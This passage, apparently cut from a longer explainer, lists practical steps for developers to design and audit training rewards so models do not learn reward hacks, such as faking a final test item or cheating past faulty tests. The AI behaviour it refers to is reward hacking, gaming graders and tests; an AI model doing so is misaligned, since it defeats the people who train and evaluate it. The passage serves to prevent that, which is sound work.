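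2. Use weak rewards where the measures are poor. Developers commonly subtract a penalty as a model's replies drift away from those it gave before training. This resembles a low rate of pay, and it leaves more of the model's existing good behaviour in place.
3. Avoid a single pass mark where partial credit makes sense, and test how much a model could gain by faking the last item.
4. Read a random sample of conversations as well as the suspicious ones, as in a good audit program. Include some with very high scores, since a successful hack will be among them.
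5. Check what the grader rejects. If it marks down a model for admitting that it doesn't know something, training will discourage honesty, just as the faulty tests rewarded cheating over correct code.
6. When reviewers find a hack, correct the grader and remove the affected scores before training continues. If the model has already learned the hack, go back to an earlier copy. A payment program can't do this with people, and it is a better remedy than any fine.
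7. Review the reward on a schedule, and ask the people who receive the calls what it leaves out. They may say that they now see less of their neighbours, which no transcript of a pleasant conversation would show.
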